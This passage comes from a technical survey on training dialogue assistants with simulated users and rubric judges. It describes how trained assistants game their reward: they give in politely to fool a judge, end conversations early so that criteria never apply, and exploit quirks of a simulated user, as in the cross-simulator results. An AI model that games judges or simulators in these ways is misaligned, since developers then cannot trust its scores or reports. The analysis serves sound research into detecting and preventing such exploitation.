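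Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a four-billion-parameter assistant, on two tasks. In the first, the assistant helps a simulated student solve a hard mathematics problem and is scored by the share of final answers that are correct. In the second, it revises a document with a simulated user who gives vague instructions and is scored by BLEU, which measures how much the final document's wording overlaps with a reference version.

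One copy of the assistant practised single replies to fixed histories. Two others held whole conversations of up to seven rounds, either with a prompted seven-billion-parameter simulator or with a "calibrated" version of it, fine-tuned on examples of user messages. These are averages over three runs with 200 test items per task, with standard deviations:

| Training | Mathematics | Editing |
|---|---|---|
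| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

Live simulation beat fixed histories consistently only in mathematics, although Wang and colleagues write that it did so in general. In editing, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator scored 7.7 points below the one trained on fixed histories and 6.1 points below the untrained model. Training with a poor simulator can evidently be worse than not training in conversation at all. The assistant trained with the calibrated simulator avoided this loss, but in editing it scored only 0.8 points above the one trained on fixed histories, less than the variation between runs. In mathematics, it scored 2.2 points above the one trained with the prompted simulator, a difference of about four problems out of 200.

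Wang and colleagues calibrated the simulator on 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations in which they had instructed a larger model, Qwen3-235B, to play the user. They describe this as grounding the simulator in human behaviour, but no people took part in the calibration or talked to any of the assistants. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the answers. The assistant trained with the calibrated simulator had therefore practised with an imitation of the user it was tested with, which could account for part of its advantage.

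The fixed histories also differed from typical logs because they came from conversations between the same large simulator and, apparently, the untrained version of the assistant. If so, they contained many of the assistant's own early mistakes, and the experiment may understate the harm from using an unrelated model's history.

Suh and colleagues used real histories for the single-reply training described earlier. They cut each WildChat conversation after every user message, so a conversation with four user messages supplied four prefixes. They used the same judges, rubric and training algorithm as with the simulators. On WildBench, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 67.9 percent of the time. It also beat all the assistants trained on role-played users and roughly tied with the one trained on the learned simulator.

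WildBench favours the single-reply assistant, because it too covers only single replies. The picture changes in whole conversations, scored out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Trained on single replies | Trained on personas | Trained on learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
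| Learned | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Learned from later conversations | 80.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The last simulator learned from conversations between users and newer assistants. Neither the first learned simulator nor the assistants being tested had trained on these conversations. With the last simulator, the persona-trained assistant scored 4.1 points lower than the assistant trained on single replies, even though only the persona-trained assistant had practised whole conversations. Real histories thus seem to help more than live practice with role-played users. A learned simulator is realistic enough for live practice to help, at least as judged by language models; the human study did not include the single-reply assistant.

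Practising whole conversations also helped in DuCA, the method that *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) uses to train sales agents. Restricting training to single turns lowered the conversion rate from 24.4 to 21.6 percent and the compliance score from 66.7 to 60.1, and lengthened conversations from 9.9 to 12.0 turns.

### When old histories do little harm

The assistant's own histories are not always the best to train on. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small model learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each next word. Histories written by the small model contain realistic mistakes, but these can lead to situations where the teacher's probabilities are unreliable. The teacher is reliable on histories it writes itself, but these may involve situations the small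 model would never reach.

Liao and colleagues replay the teacher's recorded histories and have the small model write only the next step. They sample early steps more often because the two models' histories have diverged less by then. This method matched training on the small model's own histories on search tasks, and outperformed it on mathematics problems with a Python tool when the teacher was much stronger than the small model. It was also at least four times as fast per rollout and needed no tool calls during training.

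The experiments involved software tools rather than users, and a teacher's dense feedback differs from a judge's score. But a judge or learned simulator can also be unreliable on unusual histories, so the same trade-off may apply to dialogue.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. To test how much an older model's conversation history affects this rate, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and from that of the earlier GPT-5.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates on the two sets differed by a factor of at most about 2.5.

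Differences between the replay and the real environment, such as tools that behaved differently, caused larger errors than the old histories did. The forecast for one fault involving a calculator was 21 times too low, apparently for this reason. However, the conditions were favourable for using old histories, because the two models belong to the same series and the study evaluated single replies instead of training on them. An eight-billion-parameter assistant learning from GPT-3.5's conversations could face a much larger mismatch.

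The age of the users' messages also matters. OpenAI had five of its models continue about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and warned that older public conversations may not bring out the failures that occur in current use. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were weaker than those from recent private logs, but still informative.

### Short rollouts from real prefixes

As a compromise for future work, Suh and colleagues propose starting from any turn of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. The idea comes from reinforcement learning with learned models of physical environments, where short simulations from states the agent really visited keep the model's errors from accumulating.

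In the antibiotics case, a developer might take a real conversation up to the point where the user insists, sample several replies from the assistant, and continue each for two turns. This saves the computation of simulating the earlier turns. It also tightens the error bound above. With a simulator error of 0.1 per turn, the bound falls from 1.5 to 0.3 times the maximum reward if every turn earns a reward, or from 0.5 to 0.2 if only the end does. The prefix is still mismatched because an older assistant wrote its replies, but a developer with a released product can reduce the mismatch by taking prefixes from the latest version.

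The training step should not treat the old replies as the assistant's own. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which replays saved prefixes for coding agents, excludes the prefixes from the loss so that only the new continuation changes the assistant. Otherwise, a good ending would also reinforce whatever the older model had written. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) trains on the replayed steps, but first records how probable they were under an earlier version of the model so that the update can account for where they came from.

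The simulated user also needs a hidden intent that fits the prefix. Later events can leak into the intent if the developer infers it from the complete log, the look-ahead bias Tennenholtz and colleagues describe, but an intent inferred from the prefix alone may lack facts the real user had not yet mentioned, such as the positive strep test.

The main drawback is that the assistant cannot learn behaviour whose benefits appear only after the simulation stops. Suppose the busy parent has a positive test but mentions it only when asked. If the simulation ends after one reply, the assistant gets no reward for what a question about recent tests would reveal. If it continues to the second reply, the reward can include credit for the referral to a prescriber. A user who objects twice before accepting an explanation requires an even longer simulation. A judge could estimate how an unfinished conversation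 will turn out, but its estimate would add its own error.

*TurnOPD* (2026) sets out this trade-off for distillation. Let $v_t$ be the value of the teacher's corrections at turn $t$, $c_t$ the cost of the turn, and $w_t$ the share of rollouts still running. The value per unit of cost for a simulation of $H$ turns is roughly

$$\frac{v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 + \cdots + v_H w_H}{c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \cdots + c_H w_H}.$$

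Adding a turn raises this ratio only if that turn's value per unit of cost is above the current average. Maximizing the ratio alone could make simulations too short, so they must also run long enough to reach the turns at which successful attempts finish.

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) found a similar optimum in a driving experiment, where an agent learned partly from steps simulated by a learned model of the road. The agent's average return was highest, at 371.4, with five simulated steps and fell to 285.6 with 20, as prediction errors grew and the agent overestimated the value of its actions. The five-step optimum doesn't carry over directly to dialogue, where one turn can contain several hundred words.

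Real conversations are a better guide to length. Most WildChat conversations have five or fewer user messages, which is within the limit Suh and colleagues set, so simulating two or three turns from the middle of one would often reach its natural end. Tutoring or counselling would need longer simulations. For the narrower purpose of estimating how often single replies contain misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary tests.

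Nobody appears to have tested short rollouts from real prefixes as a way to train a dialogue assistant for people. Only the opening message was real in Suh and colleagues' experiments and in the training runs in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) that begin with a user's own words. *CollabLLM* (2025) is similar in that it scores a reply by simulating a limited number of turns after a given history. Wang and colleagues reproduced its offline version, which scored no better than the untrained model in mathematics and 0.9 points better in editing. They did not vary the number of simulated turns, so their result is only weak evidence about the best length. A direct test would keep the real prefixes fixed, vary only the length of the simulation, and have people compare the resulting assistants.

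Learning directly from users after release would avoid simulator error, and the assistant turns in each history would be the assistant's own. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on a fixed set of real conversations. It predicts larger gains from continual learning but did not test this.

### Consent and privacy

A person who asks about leftover antibiotics reveals something about their health, and may also mention a name, a town or a child's illness. Using such conversations as prefixes requires permission and careful removal of identifying details. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed account identifiers and identifying information before any analysis, and published only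 aggregate rates.

Training also creates a risk that the model will reproduce parts of its training data. Excluding the user's messages from the assistant's loss should reduce this risk. The risk is higher for a learned simulator, because its whole task is to write what users wrote.

These protections also change the sample. Williams and colleagues note that their results best represent the conversations that remained after filtering. Suh and colleagues started with a version of WildChat that already excluded toxic conversations, then removed duplicates, non-English conversations and frequently copied prompts, which left 301,396 of 837,989 conversations. People who decline to share their data, or who discuss filtered subjects, may behave differently from those in the logs, and an assistant trained on the remaining prefixes gets less practice with such users.

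## Grading branched conversations with a rubric

Branching gives a developer several continuations to compare, and a judge scores each one. The score depends on how much of the conversation the judge reads and on how the rubric treats criteria that apply in only some branches.

### What the judge sees

| The judge reads | What it can settle in the antibiotics case | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
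| One user message and the reply | Whether the first answer is correct (criterion 1) | Whether a later change of mind follows insistence or evidence |
| The conversation up to one reply | Whether that reply holds firm (criterion 2) or responds properly to the test (criterion 3) | Whether the assistant gives way two turns later |
| The whole conversation | Whether the assistant ever gave way | Whether the user had a test result that never came up |
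| The whole conversation and the hidden intent or persona | Whether the assistant missed the busy parent's strep test | How a different reply would have turned out, which takes a sibling |

The judge in *RuACT* (2026) sees the least. It reads only the query and the final answer, without the model's reasoning or the criteria's weights, and gives no partial credit. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints the grading instructions for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. These show the judge the conversation but have it score only the last reply, one criterion at a time. If the assistant gives in to the user, the user thanks it, and it then wishes them a quick recovery, the judge won't penalize it for giving in. A developer has to run the judge after every reply to catch such failures in a simulated conversation.

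Suh and colleagues give their judges the most context and ask them for one overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion. This avoids having to decide which criteria apply, but the score doesn't show which reply lost points.

A judge can also grade unfairly when it sees information hidden from the assistant. If it sees the parent's strep test, for example, it may penalize the assistant for not acting on a fact that never came up in the conversation. The criterion should therefore cover something the assistant could have done, such as asking about recent tests.

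A judge that reads whole conversations grades the shared prefix again for each sibling. If its grades for the prefix differ, this reintroduces some of the noise that sharing the prefix was meant to remove. Grading the prefix once and reusing the grade avoids this.

### When siblings face different criteria

As in the earlier examples, let the score be the share of applicable criteria that the assistant meets. Suppose the assistant has two conversations and gives the same correct first answer in both. The first user accepts the answer, so only criterion 1 applies and the score is 1/1 = 1. The second user insists and the assistant gives in, so it meets one of two applicable criteria and scores 1/2. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages under GRPO are +1 and −1.

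Each advantage applies to everything the assistant wrote in its conversation, so the update encourages the correct first answer in one conversation and discourages it in the other. These effects roughly cancel if the wording is identical, but if it differs slightly, training favours whichever wording happened to be used with the agreeable user.

The comparison also fails to reward good behaviour. If the assistant had held firm, it would have scored 2/2 = 1, the same as in the conversation where the user simply accepted. Both advantages would then be zero, so the assistant would learn nothing from handling the harder conversation well.

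One remedy is to give all siblings the same planned user moves. For example, every simulated user's hidden intent might include objecting once without a new reason, so that criteria 1 and 2 apply in every branch. But the user then objects even after an explanation that would have satisfied a real person, so the assistant cannot learn which first answers prevent objections.

Averaging the scores of several continuations of each first answer preserves that information, but it takes more computation and still doesn't show which later reply went wrong.

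The most precise remedy is to grade the turn where the criterion first applies. The program resets to the insistent message and samples two replies. Criterion 2 applies to both, so the firm reply scores 1 and the other scores 0. The advantages are again +1 and −1, but now they apply to the replies that differ. The first answer is part of the prefix, so training neither reinforces nor penalizes it. Criterion 3 needs its own branching point, after a user reports the test.

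### Criteria that never applied

Many judge prompts allow only two verdicts, so a criterion that never became relevant has to count as passed or failed. The choice can change which conversation looks best:

| Conversation | Met ÷ applicable | Inapplicable counted as passed | Inapplicable counted as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, user accepts | 1/1 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Correct answer, user insists, assistant holds firm | 2/2 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
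| Correct answer, user insists, assistant gives way | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Assistant wrongly approves the pills, user says thanks | 0/1 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| Correct answer, assistant gives way, user then reports the test, assistant still recommends the old pills | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When inapplicable criteria count as passed, an assistant that wrongly approves the pills gets two-thirds of the points, because a satisfied user neither objects nor produces a test result. That is the same score as for answering correctly and then giving way, and twice the score in the last row. Because the assistant gets the point for any criterion it keeps from applying, training can favour pleasing the user, closing the conversation early, or avoiding questions that might bring up a test.

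Counting them as failed creates the opposite incentive. A correct answer that the user accepts scores only 1/3, and the assistant can double its score by provoking an objection and then holding firm.

A judge can pass criteria that don't apply, even when the developer didn't intend this. In an example from the prompt in *CoCA* (2026), the response "Apples are red" meets the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". That makes sense for a simple prohibition. But if a developer words criterion 2 as "does not give way when the user insists", a judge following the same rule will pass every conversation in which the user never insisted.

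*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, allows more than two verdicts. Its judge can mark a criterion as impossible to assess, though the prompt reserves this for rare cases, and criteria with several possible answers can include "not applicable". A developer could also have the judge first identify the user message that made the criterion apply, and have a program do the division.

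Dividing by the number of applicable criteria removes the points for events that never happened, but an assistant that has met every criterion so far still can't raise its score by continuing the conversation, only lower it. For example, it scores 1/1 if it never asks the busy parent about tests, but 1/2 if it asks, hears about the strep test and handles it badly.

The developer can remove this incentive by tying the condition to the persona instead of the conversation: "If the user has had a positive test, the assistant finds out and refers them to a prescriber." Sibling branches share a persona, so this criterion counts toward the denominator in all of them, whatever the assistant does, and an assistant that never asks about a test scores 1/2. The judge has to see the persona to apply the criterion.

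### Adding scores for single turns

Scores for single turns can locate good and bad replies, which a conversation score cannot, but they miss benefits that come later.

Qian and colleagues found that unadjusted turn rewards made training collapse. In their guessing games, clarifying questions earn no reward. Their formula subtracts the group's average conversation score from each turn's reward, so training discourages these questions whenever that average is positive.

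The paper's best method gave every turn the same reward and scored the conversation by a discounted sum, which favours early progress. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.565 across eight environments, compared with 0.508 when the score was a plain sum. Two methods that kept the discounted sum but rewarded turns in a more elaborate way gave 0.534 and 0.554.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, keep the conversation's advantage and add only penalties for single turns. They train customer-service agents on synthetic tasks, each with a target state for a database. Let $D_t$ be the number of differences between the database after turn $t$ and the target. The agent's progress and its reward for the turn are

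$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(D_t, D_0)}{D_0}, \qquad r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}.$$

If the agent tries something the rules forbid, the database rejects it and $r_t$ is a fixed penalty instead. The advantage for turn $t$ of conversation $i$ is then

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \min(r_t, 0).$$

Zeng and colleagues add penalties because a successful conversation may include a mistake that the agent later repaired, and ordinary GRPO reinforces that mistake along with the other steps. They add no bonus for progress because a step can bring the database closer to the target without being the best step available, and rewarding it further might make the model settle on a mediocre route.

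Suppose a task starts with four differences. The agent removes two, which brings its progress to 0.5, and then makes a wrong entry that lowers it to 0.25, so that turn gets a penalty of 0.25. If the conversation's advantage is +1, the mistaken turn still has an advantage of 0.75, and training encourages the mistake, though less than the other turns. If all eight attempts in the group succeed, the conversation's advantage is zero and the mistaken turn gets −0.25. The penalty therefore has the most effect when success is already common.

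In tests on τ²-bench, agents trained with the penalties completed more tasks than those trained with ordinary GRPO. Their training rewards also rose faster, with a clear gap for the 8-billion-parameter model and a small one for the 32-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn which steps mattered without the penalties.

The antibiotics case has no database, so a judge would have to assign the penalty, perhaps 0.5 on the reply that gives in. The penalty would then be only as reliable as the judge. Zeng and colleagues prefer database checks because an agent can learn to write conversations that convince a judge without completing the task.

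### The user's next message as feedback

A user's reaction is another clue to the quality of the previous reply, and getting it takes no extra work because the simulated user has to respond anyway. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses these reactions to divide credit among turns. With each message, the simulated user produces a private label describing what the message does. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing the goal counts as −1, and a vague message counts as 0.

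The method compares each reaction with those at the same turn in other conversations for the same task, which gives a reaction advantage. The total is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{i,t}^{\text{reaction}}.$$

This raised the average success rate on nine sets of τ-bench tasks from 34.7 to 40.6 percent for an 8-billion-parameter agent and from 42.5 to 52.7 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one, over three training runs at each size. Most of the gain came from telecom tasks, in which customers try things on their own phones and report whether they worked.

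A further experiment, with one run per condition, tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered:

| Reaction credit for the eight-billion-parameter agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Assigned to the preceding turn | 39.4% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% |
| Random | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 15.1% |

Extra variation between turns was evidently not enough. The reactions also helped fill a gap in the outcome signal, since 39 percent of the groups at this size were all successes or all failures.

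The antibiotics case shows where the method could go wrong. When the user insists, a correct answer gets −1 because it was challenged. Suppose one reply then holds firm and draws another objection, while a second gives way and is thanked. If the firm reply gets the higher final score, the outcome advantages are +1 for the firm reply and −1 for the other, and the reaction advantages are the reverse. The totals are +0.5 and −0.5, so training still goes in the right direction but at half strength. If the final scores tie, only the reactions count, and they favour giving way. The signal is therefore better suited to tasks where a user's approval tracks progress than to tasks where the assistant has to disagree.

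The paper acknowledges that the third turn of one conversation may be at a different stage from the third turn of another. Branching could improve the comparison because sibling responses follow exactly the same history.

A label of +1 or −1 also doesn't show how to improve a reply. *MIMESIS* uses written feedback instead. Its simulated user writes a private thought before each message. After the conversation, a coaching model reads the history, the assistant's reply, and the user's next thought and message, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. For the retired user, the note might be to explain that last winter's cold would have cleared up without the pills.

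The assistant doesn't write a new reply. Instead, a copy of it that has read the note calculates how probable each word of the original reply now seems. With $p$ as a word's probability without the note and $p'$ as its probability with it, the word's weight is

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{p'}{p}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the weight is. With $\beta = 1$, a word that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a weight of 2/3, and one that falls from 0.2 to 0.05 has a weight of 1/5. Training then makes the words more probable in proportion to their weights, on top of the usual GRPO update. The coaching term never makes a word less probable directly, so discouraging a bad reply is still up to the task reward.

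Across eight environments and nine simulated users not used in training, coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points across simulated users. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notes from that of the extra training term. The notes are also based on thoughts generated by the simulator, which may not match what a person would have thought.

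### Letting the simulated user set the reward

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* replaces the external judge with the simulated user, which privately assesses the assistant's last reply before writing each new message. The simulated user writes a thought, records whether the assistant followed the instructions, gives a rating from 1 to 5, classifies its reaction as critique, praise or neutral, and summarizes any feedback in a few words. The assistant's reward is the average rating over the conversation.

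Real logs contain no such assessments, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 238,636 of them for WildChat conversations. The model classed 14 percent of the reactions as critique and 1 percent as praise. Most users carried on without either, which suggests that a user's next message alone often shows little of what they thought.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several four-billion-parameter simulators. The external judge, where they used one, had 14 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro measured how many of the WildBench checklist requirements each assistant met:

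| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-played | External judge | 39.8 ± 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Role-played | Simulated user | 40.5 ± 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Learned, without ratings | External judge | 40.6 ± 0.2% | 5.3 |
| Learned, with ratings | External judge | 41.1 ± 1.0% | 5.5 |
| Learned, with ratings | Simulated user | 41.4 ± 0.6% | 2.5 |

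Training raised the result by 11 to 13 points, but the source of the reward changed it by less than one point. The margins are standard deviations over three rounds of sampling from each trained assistant, so they don't include variation from repeating the training. The two reward sources look equivalent on this test, and using the simulated user's ratings cut the compute by more than half.

The test was not fully independent, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the assessments that the learned simulator imitated. An assistant that earned high ratings may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. That overlap can't explain why the role-played simulator's own ratings also did as well as the judge's, since that simulator wasn't trained on Gemini's assessments.

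As a separate check, the researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those that participants had given the assistant in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The rank correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40 for the learned simulators, depending on size, and between 0.24 and 0.34 for role-played ones. Even the best simulator agreed only modestly with real users. The comparison did not include the external judge, so it doesn't show which source of reward is closer to people's opinions.

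A user's rating also measures something different from a rubric. The researchers restricted the simulated user's thoughts to what a user could notice, such as formatting or a missed instruction. This makes the ratings more realistic, but they can't reflect facts the user doesn't know. The retired user, who believes that antibiotics cure colds, may well rate a wrong approval above a correct refusal. Such a rating can't settle criterion 1 and may reward the wrong behaviour on criterion 2.

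An external judge can also catch some of the simulator's faults. A simulated user that is too easily satisfied ends the conversation early and gives a high rating, and both errors make the same poor reply look better. A judge with its own rubric might notice that the user's problem is unsolved. To keep most of the savings, a developer could use the simulated user's ratings for clarity and convenience and run a judge only on the criteria that require knowledge.

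### Judge errors and separate test judges

A judge's mistakes don't necessarily ruin training. Suppose it passes a bad reply with probability $\alpha$ and fails a good one with probability $\beta$. A good reply then passes with probability $1-\beta$ and a bad one with probability $\alpha$, so the expected difference between them is

$$(1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta.$$

With error rates of 20 and 10 percent, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the good reply still scores higher on average. This helps explain how training could tolerate an unreliable judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues it can. But in early experiments for *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the assistant hardly improved when the judge had three billion parameters instead of 14 billion.

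The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on how a reply is written. If the judge passes 60 percent of long, polite capitulations and 10 percent of curt ones, training will teach the assistant to capitulate politely and at length. Suh and colleagues warn of two such biases, one toward long answers and one toward text like the judge's own.

Long conversations give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a criterion covers every turn, such as never giving way without new evidence. If the judge wrongly sees a violation in 5 percent of harmless turns, it will fail about 40 percent of faultless ten-turn conversations. Siblings of different lengths would also face different error rates, so the assistant could score higher by keeping conversations short. Grading a turn only when a criterion applies to it limits these false alarms, and each verdict needs only the conversation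 up to that turn.

Grading several criteria at once is another source of error. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) treats interference between criteria as a flaw in the judge and tries to remove it through training. The HealthBench method avoids the problem by grading each criterion separately, but it requires more judge calls. In Suh and colleagues' setup, grading a three-item rubric this way would have raised the number of judgments per training step from 640 to 1,920.

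An assistant can learn a particular judge's biases, so its score from that judge is weak evidence of improvement. Suh and colleagues trained with judges from Alibaba's Qwen series and from Mistral, but used judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for WildBench. *RuACT* also trains with a Qwen judge and names its benchmark judges separately.

Changing the judge doesn't help with biases that most language models share. Those test judges gave the assistant trained on the learned simulator a 68 percent win rate over the untrained assistant, while people gave it 58 percent. The tasks and the form of comparison differed, so the gap isn't a direct measure of judge bias, but a test with new judges may still overstate how much improvement people will notice.

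## How a trained assistant exploits its simulated user

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward an assistant for the wrong thing, because the simulated user affects what happens in the conversation. Simulator exploitation occurs when an assistant gains reward in training through quirks of the simulated user that real users do not share.

Suppose the assistant learns to end its first answer to the busy parent with "Is there anything else I should know?" A real parent who doesn't see that the strep test matters would say no. The simulated parent mentions the test because its instructions include it. The assistant then makes the referral and deserves full marks for that conversation. But it hasn't learned to ask about recent tests, so with real parents it will miss the infection.

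### Telling exploitation from other failures

An assistant can also score too well by fooling the judge or by overfitting to the training tasks. A different change to the test exposes each failure:

| Failure | Example | Change that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploitation | A vague question makes the simulated parent reveal the test | A different simulated user, with the same tasks and judge |
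| Fooling the judge | The assistant gives in to the retired user so politely that the judge thinks it held firm | A more careful judge, reading the same transcripts |
| Overfitting to the tasks | Every cold in training hid a strep infection, so the assistant refers everyone | New tasks, with the same simulated user and judge |

A lower score with a different simulated user doesn't prove exploitation, because the new user may be harder for any assistant. It is safer to compare gains over the untrained assistant. Let $S(\pi, u)$ be the average score of assistant $\pi$ with simulated user $u$, let $\pi_0$ be the untrained assistant, and let $\pi_A$ be the one trained with simulator $A$. The part of the gain that fails to transfer to simulator $B$ is

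$$\left[S(\pi_A, A) - S(\pi_0, A)\right] - \left[S(\pi_A, B) - S(\pi_0, B)\right].$$

Even a large value may reflect narrow adaptation rather than exploitation. If every simulated customer in training gives an order number unprompted, the assistant may never learn to ask for one. It then fails with customers who leave the number out, even though it did nothing to make the simulator provide it.

Branching can distinguish an assistant that exploits its simulated user from one that has only adapted narrowly. A developer resets a conversation to one point and creates two branches, one with the trained assistant's next message and one with the untrained assistant's. The training simulator and a different user each reply to both messages. If the trained assistant is exploiting the simulator, the simulator replies more helpfully to its message than to the untrained assistant's, but the other user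 does not. If the trained assistant has only adapted narrowly, the simulator is equally helpful in both branches.

### One simulator at two temperatures

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated customer is too predictable. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of their synthetic customer-service tasks, without fine-tuning them first. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other.

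Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for word $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1.0, a ratio of 1.5. At temperature 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model picks the first word 98 percent of the time. A simulated customer at this temperature says nearly the same thing whenever it is in the same situation.

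The copy trained at 0.1 earned more reward and earned it sooner. On τ²-bench, its scores stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, its retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The copy trained at 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other copy.

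This experiment rules out two of the three failures, leaving only the assistant's dependence on the simulated customer. The reward came from comparing the final database with a target, so there was no judge to exploit. Overfitting to the training tasks cannot explain the decline either, because the benchmark used different tasks and scores on them did not fall when the training simulator played the customer.

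Zeng and colleagues suggest that the assistant learned to phrase its messages to elicit extra hints or favourable responses. Their data are equally consistent with narrow adaptation to the simulated customer. A nearly deterministic customer is easier to learn from, which could explain the higher training reward even if the customer gave no extra hints. An assistant that sees the same few phrasings for hundreds of steps could also lose skills it had at step 600, which would explain the later fall. Zeng and colleagues did not analyse the transcripts, and the comparison appears to rest on one training run at each temperature.

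This result also suggests that some of the improvement in the study's main score may be specific to customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The best agent completed 79.5 percent of τ²-bench tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model that had played the customer in its training, though at the safer temperature of 1.0. The untrained model completed 40.7 percent with the same simulator, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. However, several rival models in the same table were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer instead.

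### Testing assistants on simulators they did not train with

In a cross-simulator evaluation, each trained assistant talks to every simulated user, including those it never met in training. Suh and colleagues did this with the assistants from their main experiment. The scores are out of 100, with margins of error of 0.2 to 0.4:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained on basic role-play | Trained on role-play with real openings | Trained on role-play with personas | Trained on learned simulator |
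|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Learned from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score by 20.0 points when tested with that simulator, but by only 12.0 with the learned simulator, so 8 points of the gain did not transfer. The assistant trained with the learned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator and between 20.2 and 24.2 with the others.

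Suh and colleagues interpret the role-play results as optimization against a narrow band of simulator-specific behaviour. The first row of the table suggests that this was mostly narrow adaptation rather than a trick that worked only on the basic role-play simulator. An assistant that had learned such a trick should have beaten assistants not trained on that simulator, but the assistant trained on the learned simulator scored 88.7 there, against 88.5 for the one trained on basic role-play. A ceiling on scores with such cooperative users could hide a small advantage, but the results in the table can be explained without a trick.

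The test used a different simulated user but the same judges as in training. Some of the 12 points that transferred may therefore come from the assistant having learned what those judges score highly. That would help explain why people could not tell this assistant from the untrained one.

Cross-simulator evaluation is older than language-model users. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, credit the method to a 2005 study by Schatzmann and colleagues. They compared an agenda-based simulator with a neural one that had learned from 1,609 recorded conversations about restaurants. With each simulator they trained five dialogue systems for 1,000 conversations and five for 4,000. These are the average success rates:

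| Simulator in training | Training conversations | Tested with agenda-based simulator | Tested with neural simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 1,000 | 98.4% | 42.3% |
| Agenda-based | 4,000 | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 94.0% | 96.6% |

The agenda-trained systems were nearly perfect with their own simulator but failed more than half the time with the neural one. The neural-trained systems did well with both, but longer training made them better with their own simulator and worse with the agenda-based one. Kreyssig and colleagues saw this decline in all five neural-trained systems and suggest that they had learned to exploit shortcomings of the neural simulator. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1 eight years later.

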